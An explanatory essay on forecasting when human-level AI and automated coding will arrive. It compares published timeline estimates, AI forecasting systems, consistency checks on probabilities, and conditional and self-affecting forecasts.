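| Present speed-up | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
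|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (METR study, low end) | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 (METR study, high end) | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic survey) | 2.7 | September 2027 |

Across the whole range of evidence, the date moves by less than three years, because exponential growth quickly makes up for a low starting value. If the doubling time were ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's date would move to early 2030. The Anthropic surveys behind the five-month estimate cover fewer than four doublings, so they are weak evidence that growth will continue at that rate.

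The methods based on task length, speed-up and revenue give similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. However, the three methods share the rest of the model, and the same three people chose the inputs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

Some of the disagreement between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel should be settled soon. The panel's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. In May 2026 the best model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that figure doubles every four months, it will pass eight hours before the end of 2026.

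### Dates from forecasting companies and from their systems

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) forecasts when superhuman coders will arrive, meaning AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The company's staff made the forecast, rather than a neural network. In April 2026 one of the company's forecasters moved his date from 2032 to 2031. The table lists the main current forecasts, all made by people.

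| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if the panel agrees before 2100 | 2050 | 2039–2065 (middle 50%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2027–April 2030 (middle 80%) |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures | Automated Coder | January 2029 | January 2027–January 2050 (middle 80%) |
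| Eli Lifland, AI Futures | Automated Coder | January 2030 | June 2027–October 2070 (middle 80%) |
| FutureSearch staff | Superhuman coder | 2031 | – |

The AI Futures dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out the possibility that governments or companies deliberately slow it down. They also change quickly. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 in January 2026, and by August it had moved about two years earlier.

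FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how about 15 forecasters have changed their predicted dates. Many moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who made a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. They were reacting to the same news, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The article's author, who also moved to an earlier date, says good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they can, they should revise now.

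Neither Mantic nor Preseen appears to have published a date for human-level AI, either from its system or from its staff. Mantic says its system is built for predictions one week to one year ahead. Alexander asked two of the systems a related question, the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement is working for such a treaty, did not accept these numbers because he thought the question was unlike those the systems are known to answer well. His doubt is reasonable, but he admits that it looks bad to reject a forecaster the first time it contradicts him.

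In *AI Predicts AGI*, Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024) asked 16 ordinary language models how likely AGI was to arrive by late 2030. The models' estimates ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of 12.5%. The team considered this close to the estimate from a survey of AI researchers, which was 10% by 2027, and took the similarity as a sign that models are useful for such forecasts.

The models may have been repeating what people had written. Their training text contained many published opinions about AGI and could have included that survey, in which case their agreement with it would not be evidence of accuracy. Davide and colleagues then weighted the models to bring their combined forecast closer to the human one, which favours models that repeat human forecasts. A system that searches the web has the same problem, because a search for the date of AGI returns other people's forecasts. Its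 developer could block those pages but could not remove the opinions the model learned in training.

### Why accuracy over months may not last for decades

Forecasters who differ slightly over months can differ widely over years. Suppose one expects a measure of AI ability to double every four months and another expects it to double every five. After six months, their predictions differ by 23%, which ordinary variation between models could easily hide. After five years, one expects 15 doublings and the other 12, so their predictions differ by a factor of eight. A good record on short-term questions therefore can't show which of them is right about the long run. This fits Tetlock's earlier finding that expert accuracy declined towards chance about five years out.

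There are also no past cases of human-level AI to learn from. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the field's main weaknesses. Developers trained forecasting models on thousands of resolved questions because a single outcome carries so little information, and the arrival of human-level AI will be a single outcome. If it comes by 2035, a forecaster who gave that a 40% chance will have assigned only four times as much probability to what happened as one who gave it 10%. A forecaster would gain about the same advantage by giving the correct answer 80% on each of three ordinary questions where a rival gave it 50%.

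AI milestones that have already passed are the nearest substitute, and forecasters have mostly expected them to come later than they did. AI systems may share this bias. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September.

The best reply is that AI forecasters can do research that people making long-range forecasts rarely have time for. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources in five minutes, for $8, and worked through what would have to go right, including vaccines against more than 200 viruses, regulatory approval, public uptake and a way to measure the result. It gave a probability of 7%, Preseen's system gave 8.8%,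 and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. For a question about AI, a system could also look up how often past technologies met their developers' schedules, how fast chip factories have grown and how long regulators usually take.

Unlike a person, a system can also redo its forecast using only the information available in 2022, then 2023 and so on. If its date for human-level AI kept moving in the same direction, its developer would know that it had been reacting too slowly to the evidence. These are advantages over a hurried human expert, but wide research helps only if the sources contain the answer or good analogies for it. The agreement on colds shows only that the systems can reproduce an expert's judgment cheaply. Nobody will know before 2040 whether 7% was a good forecast.

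### Contradictions and sure profits

Forecasts can be partly tested before their outcomes are known by checking whether their probabilities contradict each other. If they do, at least one must be wrong, whatever happens later. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and Sudhir, 2024) measures contradictions by the profit a trader could make from them. If a system gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, a trader can sell it a contract on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

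Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can be checked for consistency in the same way. Suppose a system gives a 45% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2035 and, when asked separately, a 35% chance by the end of 2040. The longer period includes the shorter one, so its probability can't be lower. If each contract pays $1 when human-level AI arrives by its date, a trader can sell the system a 2035 contract for 45 cents, buy a 2040 contract from it for 35 cents, and be guaranteed a profit of at least 10 cents.

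| Human-level AI arrives | Trader receives | Trader pays | Profit, with the 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Between 2036 and 2040 | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| After 2040 or never | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

A system without such contradictions can still be badly wrong. Forecasts of 1% by 2035 and 2% by 2040 are consistent, as are forecasts of 90% and 95%, but the two pairs can't both be close to the truth. Paleka and Sudhir found that language-model forecasters with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores, which makes inconsistency a useful warning sign. But they used questions with known outcomes, and the relationship may not hold for dates decades away. They have also released a set of questions that resolves in 2028, which will test the relationship over a longer period.

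Removing a contradiction doesn't necessarily improve the forecasts. In the example, the smallest change that makes the two probabilities consistent is to set both to 40%. If the right values were 45% and 55%, this would make the one correct forecast wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested several repairs on GPT-5.1 with a news search, using questions from ForecastBench. Before any repair, the model's probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%.

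Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent values removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 3%. A language model asked to reconcile them without special training also removed every contradiction, but it made the Brier score 4% worse. The best method was a small model that Yuan and colleagues trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising each one. It removed more than 80% of the contradictions and improved the Brier score by 9%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was under 3%, so most of the benefit came from sharing evidence between questions. A system asked separately about AI in 2035 and 2040 might improve in the same way by comparing its reasoning about the two dates.

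### Models that have read only older text

Another partial test is to ask a model with an early knowledge cutoff about AI progress after that cutoff. A model released in 2023 can't have learned from its training how AI developed by 2026, so without a search tool, its forecasts for 2026 would be a fair test over three years. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI. Because telling current models to pretend ignorance doesn't work, someone would have to train a new model on old text alone.

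This test has limits that more computing power would not remove. There is less text from earlier periods, particularly about modern AI, so a model trained only on text up to 2010 would probably forecast worse than one trained on all available text, and its mistakes might reflect that weakness more than the difficulty of the question. The questions would also be chosen by researchers who know what happened, and who might ask about language models when few people in 2010 would have thought to. AI milestones tend to arrive early or late together, so a hundred questions about 2010 to 2026 would be closer to one independent test than to a hundred. Still, a model that did well from several starting years would be the best evidence yet that AI can forecast AI progress. Astral Codex Ten mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but it tested human forecasters.

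### What if governments restrict chip exports?

A government would learn more from a conditional forecast, such as when human-level AI will arrive if it restricts chip exports, than from a single date. Sarma and colleagues recommend such questions because a probability alone doesn't tell officials how their decisions would change it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year before Astral Codex Ten wrote about them in 2026, and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement and are preparing a better test. They also say that a system asked to assume fast AI progress just raises all its estimates about AI without working out the implications.

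An accurate conditional forecast can also mislead readers about a policy's effect. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and governments restrict chip exports in 80% of the fast cases but only 20% of the slow ones, because fast progress alarms them. Suppose also that restrictions lower the chance of human-level AI by 2035 by 10 percentage points in both cases.

| | Chance without restrictions | Chance with restrictions |
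|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 60% | 50% |
| Slow progress | 20% | 10% |
| Correct conditional forecast | 28% | 42% |

If exports are restricted, progress is probably fast, so the correct forecast is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Without restrictions, it is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%. Restricting exports slows AI down whether progress is fast or slow, but a reader comparing these two forecasts might conclude that it speeds AI up. A forecaster can avoid this by also making separate forecasts for fast and slow progress. Astral Codex Ten notes that covering ten yes/no factors would take about a thousand such forecasts, which is absurd for people but only moderately expensive for AI.

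The same problem affects networks that forecast data series. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) tested how well such networks predict demand and how a price change would affect it. More data improved their forecasts, but improved their estimates of the price effect only when prices had not responded to demand. If shops raise prices when demand is high, a network can learn that high prices accompany high sales. That helps it forecast next week's sales but misleads anyone who wants to know how a price rise would affect them.

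Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one condition comes true. If a government restricts exports, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, to avoid this problem. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and continue the game many times to measure the effect. Skill at forecasting the game may not transfer to real politics. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models in simulated worlds, cautions that good results on it do not validate policy advice for human societies.

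In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, and how this would affect society, if AI systems achieved certain measurable results. The survey was too small to settle much, but its design ties long-range opinions to events that may happen soon, so researchers can check the matching forecasts if those events occur.

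Sometimes no single probability can be right, because people react to the forecast itself. Suppose a government will pause AI development if a trusted system puts the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 30% or more. With a pause the chance is 10%, and without one it is 60%. Any forecast of 30% or more would then make the true chance 10%, and any lower forecast would make it 60%, so every forecast would be wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes conditional forecasts as a solution. The system would forecast "10% with a pause, 60% without", and both parts would be correct. This problem will matter more as AI forecasters gain influence over AI policy.

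### Parity and the limits of forecasting

An AI system could win every forecasting contest and still fall far short of human-level AI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, because that definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation. A forecasting question comes with written rules, public evidence and a short deadline, and requires only a number, while most jobs involve longer projects, private information and other people. Parity with top forecasters might still be a sign that human-level AI is near, since forecasting draws on reading, general knowledge and judgment about people. Alexander considers it a bigger achievement than chess or Go for that reason.

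Parity is also weaker evidence of general ability if the best people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Alexander quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who think this is the case and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Near such a limit, large differences in skill have little effect on scores. For example, on events that truly have an 80% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.16, and one who is always off by 10 percentage points expects 0.17.

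The evidence that forecasting accuracy is near a limit is mixed. Astral Codex Ten discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets had only 3% to 6% less error than simple statistical models on sports results and film revenues. On the sports questions, though, this gain was half as large as the gain from knowing the two teams' records. Leagues also try to keep matches even, which makes sport unusually hard to predict.

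The post then roughly estimates where AI might level off, on a scale where the average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improved on the best people by as much as markets improved on the simple models, it would reach 56. If it beat a leading team of forecasters by as much as that team claims to beat ordinary superforecasters, it would reach 65. Some of the reference values are guesses, so these figures show only that forecasts could be substantially better than the best people's. The author gives AI about a 70% chance of far surpassing them. Alexander expects a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive one within two.

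The date of human-level AI may be more predictable in principle than a football match. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a sufficiently brilliant forecaster could work out whether current methods will lead to AGI and how the economy would respond, leaving almost no randomness in whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. That seems too strong, because the answer also depends on wars, elections, investment and laws that nobody has yet proposed. But if the technical part is predictable, a better forecaster could give a much narrower range of dates than present forecasts do. Lifland's middle 80% interval for the Automated Coder alone runs from 2027 to 2070.
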